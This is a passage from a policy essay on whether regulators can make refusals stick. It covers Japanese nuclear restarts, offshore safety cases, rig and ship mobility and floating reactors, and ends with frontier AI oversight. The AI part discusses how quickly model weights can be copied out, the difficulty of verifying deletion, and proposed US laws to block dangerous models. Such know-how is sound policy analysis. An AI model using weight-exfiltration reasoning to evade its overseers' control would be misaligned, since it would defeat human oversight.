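The deception worked for a while. According to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026), the Authority broadly approved the plant's earthquake figures in September 2023. A whistleblower then alerted the Authority, and the scandal became public in January 2026. The bargaining formula assumes that the regulator knows what is wrong with the plant. But the regulator usually depends on the owner for its data, and an owner who loses ¥22 billion a month has a strong reason to hide problems.

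### The refusals that never happened

Hamaoka does not appear in the table because nobody refused it. Chubu withdrew both applications on 25 September 2026 and says it will reapply after reorganizing. The Authority told Jiji Press that no company had withdrawn an application over misconduct before (*Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*, 2026). The effect on the reactors is much the same as a refusal, since they stay shut and the review must start again.

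Japan shows how much such a count can miss. Japan Today's *Japan FY2025 nuclear output highest since 2011 crisis at 34% of capacity* reports that the country had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident and has 33 operable now. Of the 21 that have closed for good, ten were TEPCO's reactors in Fukushima prefecture. Owners chose to close the other eleven, mostly older or smaller ones, rather than apply to restart them. The formula predicts this choice for plants with few years of earnings left. The new rules may have closed more reactors this way than through formal decisions, but nobody can say which of the eleven the Authority would have refused.

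The owners of eight operable reactors have never applied, while the owners of the other 25 finished reactors have. By the end of 2025 the Authority had cleared 18 of the 25 and refused only Tsuruga 2. The rest were still waiting, and the owner of the two at Hamaoka has since withdrawn its applications. The owners of some of the 18 built sea walls and strengthened their plants to get approval, so the single refusal is weak evidence that the Authority seldom says no. The number of approvals doesn't show what those companies would have done if the Authority had been known to give way.

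The seven plants in the table have the opposite problem because they were chosen for being famous, and a finished reactor that never runs is more likely to become famous than one whose owner replaced some pipes. They show that a refusal can hold even after billions have been spent, and that the reasons can have little to do with the safety regulator, but they don't show how often refusals hold.

A better test would list every finished plant in which inspectors found a serious fault over some period. For each plant, it would record what the fix would have cost, what the owner had already spent, and whether the owner fixed the fault, closed the plant or got permission to run with the fault.

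The list might not need to be long. Suppose, using invented rates, that authorities would let two out of three such plants run uncorrected if Humphrey and Douglas were right, but only one in ten if the bargaining view were right. With ten plants, one could decide for Humphrey and Douglas if four or more ran uncorrected, and for the bargaining view otherwise. This rule would be wrong no more than about 2% of the time, whichever view was true. The ten would have to be all the plants in the list or a random selection from it, which the famous cases are not.

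Comparing refusal rates would take far more cases. Suppose regulators refuse 20% of applications before construction and 10% after it. A study would need about 200 applications at each stage, or 400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The world has only about 440 operating reactors, and many of them share an owner, a design and a regulator, so their applications are not independent.

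Japan's 25 applications are probably the best place to look for the ten. All of them concern finished plants, and the Authority judged them under one set of rules. It also publishes the papers from its review meetings, so a researcher could check what fault it raised in each case, what it first demanded and what it finally accepted. The result would describe a regulator created after a disaster, in a country that remembered it, so researchers would need a similar count in the United States before applying the answer elsewhere.

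## Rigs, ships and floating reactors: what changes when the installation can move

None of the owners in the previous section could move a refused plant to another country, so those seven cases cannot show how much a regulator's hold depends on immobility. Offshore regulators apply much the same rules to fixed platforms and to drilling rigs that may be working off Africa next year. If immobility matters, we would expect owners who can leave to do so when refused, or regulators to ask less of them for fear that they will.

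### How often offshore regulators decline a safety case

Australia's offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), decided on 14 new safety cases and 99 revisions of existing ones in 2025, according to its *Quarterly Tables 2025*. It accepted 86% of the new cases and 82% of the revisions, so it turned down 20 of the 113.

That year was typical. From 2021 to 2025, NOPSEMA decided on about 460 safety cases, according to the yearly totals in its *Annual Tables 2026* (2026), and accepted 379, according to its *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025*. It therefore declined a little more than one in six.

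NOPSEMA refuses much more often than Japan's nuclear regulator, but most of its refusals have milder consequences for the operator. Operators must revise a safety case at least every five years, according to an explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), and most decisions concern these revisions. If NOPSEMA rejects a revision, the earlier case stays in force and the operator can keep running without the proposed change. Rejecting a new case stops an activity from starting, but NOPSEMA did that only twice in 2025, and the operator can then submit a better case. The tables don't record what finally happens to a rejected case, so they show how often NOPSEMA refuses but not how often its refusals stick.

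NOPSEMA rarely threatens to shut an installation that already has permission. Between January 2017 and March 2026 it issued 86 safety improvement notices, which require a correction, and 12 prohibition notices, which stop a dangerous activity. It gave notice only three times that it intended to withdraw its acceptance of a safety case.

Fixed and mobile installations each accounted for about half of the cases NOPSEMA accepted in 2025. It does not break down refusals the same way, so these figures don't show whether it is more lenient with owners who could leave. NOPSEMA attributes the rise in acceptances that year, from 73 to 93, to drilling rigs that companies brought to Australia. The owners of those rigs could have looked for work elsewhere, but the prospect of a refusal did not keep them away. It may have deterred others, who would not appear in the statistics.

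Britain publishes less. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) gives the number of safety case submissions HSE assessed between 2017 and 2021, which was 492, but not the number it rejected. From 2012 to 2021 HSE served 287 improvement notices and 35 prohibition notices offshore. It served no prohibition notices in 2021.

The regulator's work continues after it accepts a safety case. HSE explains in its guidance, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, that acceptance is a matter of professional judgment and "does not mean that the installation is safe". In 2021 HSE's inspectors rated about a quarter of the topics they examined as poor or worse, on installations that all needed an accepted case to operate.

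### Prelude

Shell's Prelude is a floating factory, 488 meters long, that draws gas from a field off Western Australia and cools it into liquefied natural gas (LNG) for export. Samsung built the hull in South Korea, and tugs brought it to Australia in 2017. Tugs could also tow it away, although Shell designed it to stay at the field for about 25 years. In early 2022, Energy News Bulletin's *More Prelude power issues "foreseeable and credible"* described it as a "$20 billion-plus vessel".

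Late on 2 December 2021 Prelude lost all power. For the next three days the crew had only intermittent electricity, which affected communications, drinking water, sewage treatment and evacuation by helicopter or boat. Seven people needed treatment for heat-related conditions. Inspectors who visited on 8 and 10 December concluded that Shell did not sufficiently understand the risks of its own power system, including how it could fail and how to recover it.

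On 23 December the regulator issued Direction 1860, a legally binding order. NOPSEMA's *Direction* (2021) required Shell to review the incident, plan corrections and report progress every month. Before producing any more gas, Shell also had to demonstrate that Prelude could safely recover essential power after a failure. Offshore Engineer's *Regulator Orders Shell to Keep Prelude FLNG Output Shut* (2021) reported that production had already stopped with the loss of power, so the order prevented a restart.

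NOPSEMA closed the direction in March 2022, about 12 weeks after issuing it. Oil & Gas Journal's *NOPSEMA grants approval for Shell Prelude FLNG restart* (2022) reported the approval on 21 March, and Prelude resumed production the following month. The refusal stayed in force until Shell had satisfied the regulator, and neither a court nor a minister intervened.

Fines cannot explain why Shell obeyed. A company that broke the order could be fined up to 10,000 penalty units, or A$2.1 million at the value NOPSEMA quoted, plus up to A$210,000 for each further day. When Prelude restarted, single cargoes were selling for around $30 per million British thermal units, according to *Journal of Petroleum Technology*'s "Shell Restarts Prelude FLNG Project". At that price, a day's output at Prelude's full capacity of 3.6 million tonnes a year would have been worth about $15 million. Shell sold much of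 its gas under contracts at other prices, and Prelude seldom ran at full capacity, but the fine would still have been small beside the income. But individuals who broke the order faced up to five years in prison, and Shell needed NOPSEMA's acceptance for everything else it did in Australian waters.

Towing Prelude away would not have helped Shell. NOPSEMA addressed the order to Shell both as the operator of the vessel and as the holder of the production license for the field. Prelude floats, but it had little value elsewhere because Shell could not have produced the same gas under another government and had built the vessel's processing plant for that field.

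Shell restarted Prelude when governments badly wanted gas. *Shell Gets Approval to Restart Production from Prelude FLNG* (Paul, Reuters) reported that the outage had helped push up LNG prices in December, and that they reached record highs after Russia invaded Ukraine in February. High prices gave Shell a reason to finish its repairs and officials a reason to accept them, so we cannot use the timing to choose between the bargaining view and Humphrey's. A small fire stopped production again in December 2022. The fire does not prove that NOPSEMA had accepted too little, since a facility can satisfy its regulator and still have hazards.

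### The rigs that left the Gulf of Mexico

A drilling rig makes a better test because its owner usually has no stake in the field. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the rig BP was using when its well blew out in April 2010, and hired it out for roughly half a million dollars a day. BP had paid the US government $34 million in 2008 for the lease, which gave it the right to drill in one block of seabed.

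At the end of May 2010 the US Interior Department suspended new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which idled 33 rigs. Companies that supplied the rigs sued, and in June a federal judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the suspension as too broad. In July the department replaced it with one based on the type of equipment instead of water depth, and lifted that one in October. It approved no deepwater well of the suspended kind until 28 February 2011.

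The moratorium applied to rig owners with good safety records as well as bad ones, and no repair they made could end it early. Owners therefore had more reason to leave than after an ordinary refusal, and the industry warned that many would.

Diamond Offshore announced in July that its Ocean Endeavor would go to Egypt, and its Ocean Confidence went to the Republic of Congo soon afterwards. But John Broder and Clifford Krauss reported in the New York Times that only two of the 33 rigs had left by late August. Later industry counts put the total at around ten, most of which went to Africa and Brazil.

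Moving a rig across an ocean takes weeks, and the rig earns little on the way unless a customer pays for the trip. The owner also needs a customer at the other end. Many of the idle rigs had contracts that ran for years. Some oil companies kept paying a reduced rate for them, while others tried to cancel, arguing that the moratorium was beyond their control. An owner who expected drilling to resume within months could lose more by leaving than by waiting. More rigs left as the delay went on. Regulators may therefore keep a hold over movable equipment during a temporary refusal that they would lose if the refusal were permanent.

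The lease holders could not leave in the same way. A lease covers a fixed block, and the holder cannot recover the money paid for it. Deepwater leases also expire after a set number of years unless the holder drills. An oil company could send its rigs and engineers to another country, as some did, but if it left the Gulf it would lose the value of every block it held there.

These companies did what the bargaining view predicts. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell pledged $1 billion for a system to cap and contain a deepwater blowout. No such system had been ready for the disaster in April. The Interior Department then required companies to show they could contain such a blowout before it would approve their wells. The first approval, in February 2011, went to Noble Energy, which had started its well four days before the disaster and had since arranged for containment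 equipment. The companies also bargained for more time, and in 2011 the department offered holders of many deepwater leases an extra year to drill.

Rig owners without leases had less to gain from such investments, and some fought the delays instead. Ensco, a rig company, sued, and on 17 February 2011 Feldman ordered the department to decide on five applications within 30 days. Noble got its approval 11 days later. The court order may have hastened it, but Noble had also met the new requirement.

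The moratorium stopped new deepwater drilling in the Gulf, though existing wells went on producing. Some rigs left for countries where the Interior Department did not write the rules, and the hazard moved with them. The rig count doesn't show whether the world's total risk rose, because those rigs may have drilled wells that others would have drilled anyway. The oil still drew other rigs to the Gulf, and by the end of 2012 at least as many were drilling in deep water there as before the blowout.

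### How Norway screens rigs before they arrive

Norway issues separate permissions to a mobile rig's owner, which can leave, and the field's operator, which can't. The owner needs an Acknowledgement of Compliance, which has been compulsory for drilling rigs since 2004. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024) issues it after examining the rig's technical condition and the owner's organization and management system. The owner has to compare the rig with the Norwegian rules, list where it falls short and explain what it will do about each shortfall. The regulator can then audit the company and inspect the rig.

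The acknowledgment does not allow anyone to drill. The oil company that wants to hire the rig must apply separately for consent to use it for a particular job. The regulator can therefore assess a rig once and use the result for many wells, but still refuse a job for which the rig or the oil company is unsuitable.

Britain assigns responsibility in a similar way. Under its earlier safety case regulations, HSE expected the case for a drilling rig to come from the rig's owner and the case for a production platform from its operator. A production platform that moved to a new location needed a revised case.

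If Norway turns down a rig, the owner can take it to another country the next week, but the refusal still keeps it out of Norwegian waters. An oil company that wants the oil there has a reason to ask about the regulator's acknowledgment before signing a contract, which helps enforce the refusal.

Screening can also give an owner a financial reason to keep a rig where it is. An owner who spends many millions of dollars to meet Norwegian standards for noise, cranes or living quarters may recover little of that money from customers off West Africa. Like the Tastee-Freeze machines, the rig loses part of its value if it leaves.

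This arrangement works only for a country with oil that companies want. A country with a poor field would have to compete for rigs, and its demands could leave it with none.

### Ships and their flags

The Deepwater Horizon rig sailed under the flag of the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state with about 40,000 people. A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, and that state sets and enforces most of the rules on its construction, equipment and crew. Owners can choose among registries, and registries earn fees from the ships they attract. More than 70% of the world's shipping capacity is now registered outside the owner's country, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40% of the world total.

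The Law of the Sea Convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. But in a 1999 case about the tanker Saiga, the tribunal that interprets the convention decided that other states could not refuse to recognize a ship's nationality because it lacked such a link.

Ship registration shows how little hold a regulator has when owners can easily leave. A shipowner who dislikes one registry's demands can move to another by paying some fees and filing paperwork, often without changing the ship's route. In the terms of the outside-value formula, S is almost as large as V, so the owner will accept only light demands. The flag state's licensing power is formally as complete as a nuclear regulator's, because a ship without a flag loses most of its legal protection at sea. But dozens of other governments issue the same permission. The license view therefore needs qualifying, since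 a license gives a regulator power over a movable asset only if the owner cannot get an equally good one elsewhere.

Governments responded by regulating ships in the ports they have to visit. In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later 14 European countries agreed in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Under port state control, as this system is called, inspectors check a ship against international conventions and can detain it until the owner corrects serious faults. They inspect ships with poor records more often. A ship whose flag has a bad record can be banned from every port in the group after repeated detentions. The first ban lasts at least three months, and each further ban lasts longer. The members carry out about 17,000 inspections a year and detain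 roughly one ship in 25.

For *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008), Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff followed ships that Swedish inspectors had examined between 1996 and 2001 and found that the number of deficiencies fell by 63% by the next inspection. Some of that fall may be chance, since a ship with an unusually bad result tends to do better next time whatever its owner does. Ships that stopped calling at Swedish ports after a bad inspection are also missing from the later figures.

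A country with a large market can go further and set its own standard. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress required new tankers calling at American ports to have double hulls, whatever flag they flew, and phased out older single-hulled ones by 2015 at the latest. Owners could have sent their tankers elsewhere but would have lost one of the world's largest oil importers as a customer. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, adopted a similar rule for new tankers worldwide.

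Port inspectors lose their hold over ships that can do without their ports. Hundreds of older tankers now carry Russian oil outside Western sanctions, and many often change names and flags. In April 2025 Estonia detained one, the Kiwala, which had no valid registration. Inspectors recorded 40 deficiencies and released it about two weeks later, after corrections. In September French forces boarded the ship, by then renamed, off France's Atlantic coast, and it sailed on within days. Its owner's customers did not need it to call at a European port.

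### Reactors that move

Nuclear reactors have gone to sea for 70 years, mostly in naval vessels, which civilian regulators do not license. The few civilian ones show what an owner still needs once the reactor can travel.

Japan's nuclear-powered ship Mutsu leaked radiation through its shielding during its first power tests, in the Pacific in September 1974. Fishermen and other residents refused to let it return to its home port, and it stayed at sea for about six weeks, until the government promised to find it another base. The Mutsu could go anywhere on the ocean, but it needed a harbor, and the people who lived beside the harbor had much the same power as the residents of Long Island.

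Russia's Akademik Lomonosov is the only floating nuclear power station now in operation. It is a barge with two reactors that supply up to 70 megawatts of electricity, about a fourteenth of a large land-based reactor's output. Its owner, the state company Rosatom, planned to fuel the barge in St. Petersburg, where it was built, and then tow it around Scandinavia. Residents protested, and Norway objected to fueled reactors being towed along its coast. In 2017 Rosatom agreed to load the fuel in Murmansk, in the Russian Arctic. The barge has supplied the remote port of Pevek since December 2019. Norway had no authority to license the plant, so it used diplomacy to get the fueling site changed. The case offers little evidence about refusals by foreign regulators, because the builder, owner, regulator and customer were all Russian.

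Offshore Power Systems, an American company formed by Westinghouse and Tenneco, planned in the 1970s to build identical floating nuclear plants in Florida under a single manufacturing license and tow them to customers. A New Jersey utility ordered the first ones but canceled in 1978 as growth in electricity demand slowed. In 1982 the NRC issued the license, which covered eight plants, but nobody bought one. The license would have settled design questions for all eight, but each customer would still have needed permission for the place where its plant was moored.

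Some developers of microreactors, which are small enough to travel by truck, ship or aircraft, want to load the fuel in a factory, deliver the sealed reactor, run it for several years and take it back. In June 2025 the NRC decided that loading fuel in a factory would not count as operating a reactor if built-in features prevented a chain reaction. An American customer still needs a license for the site. Sending a reactor abroad requires an NRC export license and, in most cases, a cooperation agreement between the two governments.

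Microreactors designed to be moved would considerably change the bargaining between owners and regulators. If a regulator shut down a fueled microreactor over a fault in the site or the local staff, its owner might recover most of the cost by installing it somewhere else, so it would have less reason to make expensive corrections. If the fault was in the reactor itself, moving it would help only if the next regulator was less careful. A reactor that has run is also far harder to move than a new one because its fuel is intensely radioactive. The owner would need transport approval, a route and a place that would accept it, so even a reactor designed to travel could be stuck where it is.

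International rules are still designed for reactors that stay in one place or for a world with few nuclear ships. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only land-based power plants. The international convention on safety at sea covers nuclear merchant ships. The flag state must approve a ship's safety assessment, and the governments of the countries it plans to visit must receive the assessment in advance, so they can judge it for themselves and have a chance to refuse the ship. But the detailed IMO code dates from 1981 and was written for pressurized water reactors, while many of the new designs use other coolants. The 1962 convention on who pays for an accident on a nuclear ship never came into force.

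The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that sets nuclear safety standards, took up the problem in 2025 with a project called ATLAS (Atomic Technologies Licensed for Applications at Sea), which is meant to help governments agree on how to license, secure and inspect such reactors. That June, the IMO decided to revise its 1981 code. The IAEA can write standards and check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, but it cannot license a reactor or shut one down. If states accept a reactor on its flag state's license alone, owners will be able to shop for a lenient flag state, as shipowners do. Owners will be in a position closer to that of a rig owner in Norway if each port or host state keeps the right to refuse, though they will then need a separate review in every country.

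### Industries that can leave and industries that can't

Single cases cannot show how much mobility matters on average. Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier tried to measure its effect for pollution rules in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005). Economists had expected strict environmental rules to drive industry abroad, but most studies had found little sign of this in trade figures. Ederington and colleagues suspected that averaging across all industries hid an effect on those that could move.

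Using data on American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992, they compared what firms in each industry spent on controlling pollution with net imports (imports minus exports) of the same kind of goods. If rules push production abroad, net imports should rise in the industries whose costs rise. They then tested whether the link was weaker in industries that are hard to relocate, judged by features such as product transport costs, the fixed cost of a plant and how closely firms cluster together.

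In simplified form, the model is

M = a + bE + c(E × F) + other factors,

where M is net imports relative to the industry's output, E is the share of its costs that goes on pollution control, and F is how hard it is to move. The effect of a rise in E is b + cF. If mobility matters, b is positive and c is negative, so the same cost increase brings in fewer imports when the industry is more firmly rooted. The other factors include tariffs and lasting differences between industries, so the comparison is mainly between changes within an industry over time.

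For most industries, pollution control was a small part of total costs and had no clear relationship with trade. But Ederington and colleagues found a statistically significant effect on imports from developing countries, and another in industries that polluted heavily and could move easily. They also found that the industries with the highest pollution control costs tended to be the least mobile. An average across all industries therefore mostly reflects how costly rules affect firms that cannot easily leave.

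The last finding has two possible explanations. Heavy industries such as cement may be dirty and hard to move for the same physical reasons. Governments may also have demanded more from firms that could not leave, as the bargaining view implies. The study was not designed to separate these explanations.

Its measure of regulation also has a weakness. If the dirtiest firms in an industry close or move abroad, the remaining firms will spend less on pollution control on average, and the rules will look cheaper than they were. Levinson and M. Scott Taylor tried to correct for this kind of error in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008). They found a clearer effect on American imports from Canada and Mexico, although a 1% rise in pollution control costs still went with a rise of less than 1% in net imports.

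Both studies measure whether activity moved, which is the second part of the test for a refusal that sticks. They do not show that American regulators lost control of the factories that stayed, and a rise in imports does not prove that any particular factory relocated. The rules also raised costs only slightly, whereas a refused license stops a plant's income and gives its owner a much stronger reason to move. Even the most mobile industries in the data had factories, machines and workers to leave behind, so the estimates probably understate how readily an owner would move something like a shipment of AI chips.

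## What a regulator can hold on to in a frontier AI model

A regulator that wants to stop an AI model gets much less help from sunk capital and a fixed site than a nuclear regulator does, because the model's weights can be copied to another continent in minutes while the developer keeps the original. Even a drilling rig, which can move, takes weeks to cross an ocean and can drill in only one place at a time. The AI regulator has to rely more on the law and on political support, both of which were weak in 2026.

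### What a finished model is worth elsewhere

A developer cannot recover the electricity and months of expensive chip time spent on training a model, so the model is as much a sunk cost as a reactor. But the weights, unlike a reactor, work as well in Ireland or Singapore as in California, so a developer that one country refuses can still sell the model in the others.

Unlike a rig owner, the developer does not have to choose between countries. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will earn $3 billion worldwide, $300 million of it in one country. That country's regulator can make demands costing up to $300 million before the developer would do better to leave. A government that could also stop the developer from selling abroad could make demands costing up to $3 billion. A government's hold therefore depends on how much of the developer's income it can cut off, which depends only partly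 on where the model was trained.

Europe has some leverage of this kind, "even if it's not much", according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. The article argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and others count on European revenue to help pay for training runs and data centers that cost billions, and that the American market alone may not cover the cost.

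Models also lose their value much faster than reactors. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, if a regulator holds a model back for a year, rivals can match it with between a third and a sixtieth of the computing its developer used. A short delay may therefore hurt an AI developer more than the owner of a reactor with forty years to run. But the same estimates mean that a refusal delays a capability only briefly if other companies are free to keep working.

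The developer's lasting assets are its researchers and their knowledge, which it uses to build the next model. This makes it more like the high-technology manufacturers in Kobrin's study than a copper mine. A government that wants the next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one.

### A file of one terabyte

Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models, those whose developers have published them, at around 1 terabyte in total. That is what a trillion weights take up if each occupies one byte. A 10-gigabit-per-second line, which is ordinary equipment for a large company, would carry the file in about 13 minutes:

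1 terabyte = 10<sup>12</sup> bytes = 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> bits per second = 800 seconds, or 13 minutes 20 seconds.

Real transfers run somewhat slower than the line's full speed, and companies that keep their weights secret do not publish their file sizes. Even a file ten times larger would take less than two and a quarter hours to transfer.

A developer can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting the total traffic leaving the computers that hold them. At 10 megabits per second, a 1-terabyte copy would take just over nine days, which leaves time to notice. But the developer controls the limit and could lift it to move the weights itself.

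Copying also makes it hard to check that a refusal has worked. An inspector can see that a reactor is off but has no comparable way to see that a model is gone, because ordinary training already creates many copies on different chips and saves numerous versions along the way, as Barnett explains. An outsider might steal a copy by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and the developer could take one far more easily. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and even a developer that had deleted everything might be unable to prove it to another government.

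Once a developer publishes the weights, a regulator has almost nothing left to control. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips for training but only a small cluster of them to run. Thousands of people may have the file, and each can use it without asking the developer. If only a limited group had received it, the authorities might still stop it from spreading, but it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

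Barnett concludes that governments should be able to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. This argument is stronger than Douglas's for making the safety finding before construction, because a determined official can still shut a finished plant but may not find every copy of a finished model. It depends, however, on training continuing to need far more chips than running a model does, and Barnett concedes that future methods might blur the difference.

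Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training their own model on its answers. A rule against exporting weights does not prevent this technique, called distillation.

Many developers want to keep their weights secret, which helps the regulator. A competitor that obtained Anthropic's weights could sell much the same service without paying for the training. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to protect the weights better. As long as a developer guards its weights this closely, a government that controls the developer largely controls the model.

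### Who needs permission

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a license to run an AI model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from early June 2026, asked developers only for voluntary access to their models and did not require approval before deployment, according to 杨's *Anthropic CEO：政府应有权阻止、限制高风险新AI模型的部署*. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* adds that the order set up a classified government assessment of what models can do in cyberattacks. The federal government had come closest to licensing weights with a January 2025 Biden administration rule that would have required a license to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply.

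The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, test the models and reduce serious risks, but they can release a model without the Commission's consent. The Commission can later require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the fine for refusing can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. This is rather like port state control, which applies to foreign ships because they want to use the port.

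Several proposals in 2026 would have given American officials more power to stop a model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing in an essay published on 10 June. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

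Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The company confirmed that it had been showing the draft to lawmakers, and its spokesperson said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" (The Business Times, *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). The day before the leak, Anthropic had sent related advice to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI systems improving their successors, and "pacing the frontier".

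| Proposal | Who could block a model | What they could block, and when |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | The federal government | Deployment of dangerous models |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (October 2026) | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., if the Commerce Department asks; no other agency | Release or use, if there is an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
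| Anthropic's letter to California (October 2026) | A court, if the state's attorney general asks | Release, use inside the company or further work, if there is a near-term risk of catastrophic harm |
| Amodei's statement (30 November 2026) | Regulators | Models that pose an unacceptable risk, and training or deployment above set capability thresholds without matching safeguards |

Critics of Anthropic's draft bill focused on how hard it would be to block a model under it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, felt "viscerally angry" about it. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* points out that the people who wrote the draft work for a company it would regulate.

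The main difference from a nuclear license is who bears the burden of proof. Mixed evidence was enough to keep the Tsuruga reactor off. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and the developer could carry on if the evidence was mixed. Evidence about AI models is likely to be mixed, since nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for the most capable ones. By the time a risk is imminent, somebody may have copied the weights.

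One advantage of the draft is that a judge would require the government to give its reasons, and a company could answer them. In June, Anthropic had argued for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A regulator that has to explain itself to a court is also less likely to act on a politician's whim. But the draft would apply this protection to every decision to block a model, including urgent ones.

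The draft would also let developers pay the independent evaluators who check their models, as long as payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Stanciuc quotes two objections. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer complained that the draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Ship registries compete for owners in much the same way.

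Anthropic's advice to Newsom dealt with part of this problem by proposing that companies pay into a state-run fund instead of paying the auditors directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*). Five days later, OpenAI sent Newsom recommendations that supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models.

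Amodei's November statement moved closer to a permission regime. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that, under his proposal, regulators could block training as well as deployment when a model passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, though developers themselves might not need a license. Amodei also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. This resembles a hold point at a nuclear site, except that the wait would end after a set time rather than when an inspector is satisfied. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, which is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants in law.

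In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports the testing requirement but doubts that it would have "teeth". The major developers already test their models before release, often with outside help, so a rule that only required tests would change little. The blogger also accuses Anthropic of writing one safety document to satisfy California's AI law and using another for its real decisions. If that is right, the legal document somewhat resembles the Nimrod safety case, which officials approved but nobody relied on.

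No version of these proposals had become law by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes US AI legislation as largely stalled. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised to act, but Trump could resist. Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI.

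Even a strict American license would reach only some developers and users. It would bind a company like Anthropic, which has offices, staff and customers in the country. It would be much harder to enforce against a person running downloaded weights on a few chips, and it would not bind a developer in China. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian governments to build advanced AI first. He would instead stop shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end Chinese companies' remote use of data centers outside China. If a foreign rival released an equally dangerous model after an American refusal, the refusal would have failed in the same way as one that sends a rig to another country's waters.

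### Harm without neighbors

A reactor most threatens the people who live near it, but a model can harm people far from where it was built. A criminal could use a model trained in California to attack a hospital in Poland from a computer in a third country. Barnett goes further and argues that a catastrophically dangerous model would threaten the whole world wherever it was built.

Political support for refusing a frontier model is weaker because the people at risk may live in a country whose government has no authority over the developer. Voters where the developer has its headquarters may gain jobs and tax revenue while bearing only a small part of the risk. Suffolk County could refuse to plan an evacuation for the Shoreham nuclear plant, but no county has a comparable task to refuse when a developer releases a model.

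Users, by contrast, live everywhere and notice immediately if a model disappears. Barnett expects whole economies to become dependent on AI, so that a government that wants to restrain it will face opposition from businesses and the public as well as from developers. Humphrey worried about a few officials and investors who would want a finished reactor to run, whereas a popular model may have millions of paying customers who want it to stay available.

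Voters can still object to a risk that has no particular location. Stanton quotes an observer who thinks voters showed in the November 2026 midterms that they were unhappy about AI. But general unhappiness gives a regulator less support than a neighbor with a lawyer does, because it isn't directed at any one decision. Governments may also act because they fear harm to themselves, with or without voters behind them, as the American government did in June 2026.

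### The order of 12 June

Two days after Amodei's first essay, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive told the company to cut off all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government thought it had found a way to bypass protections.

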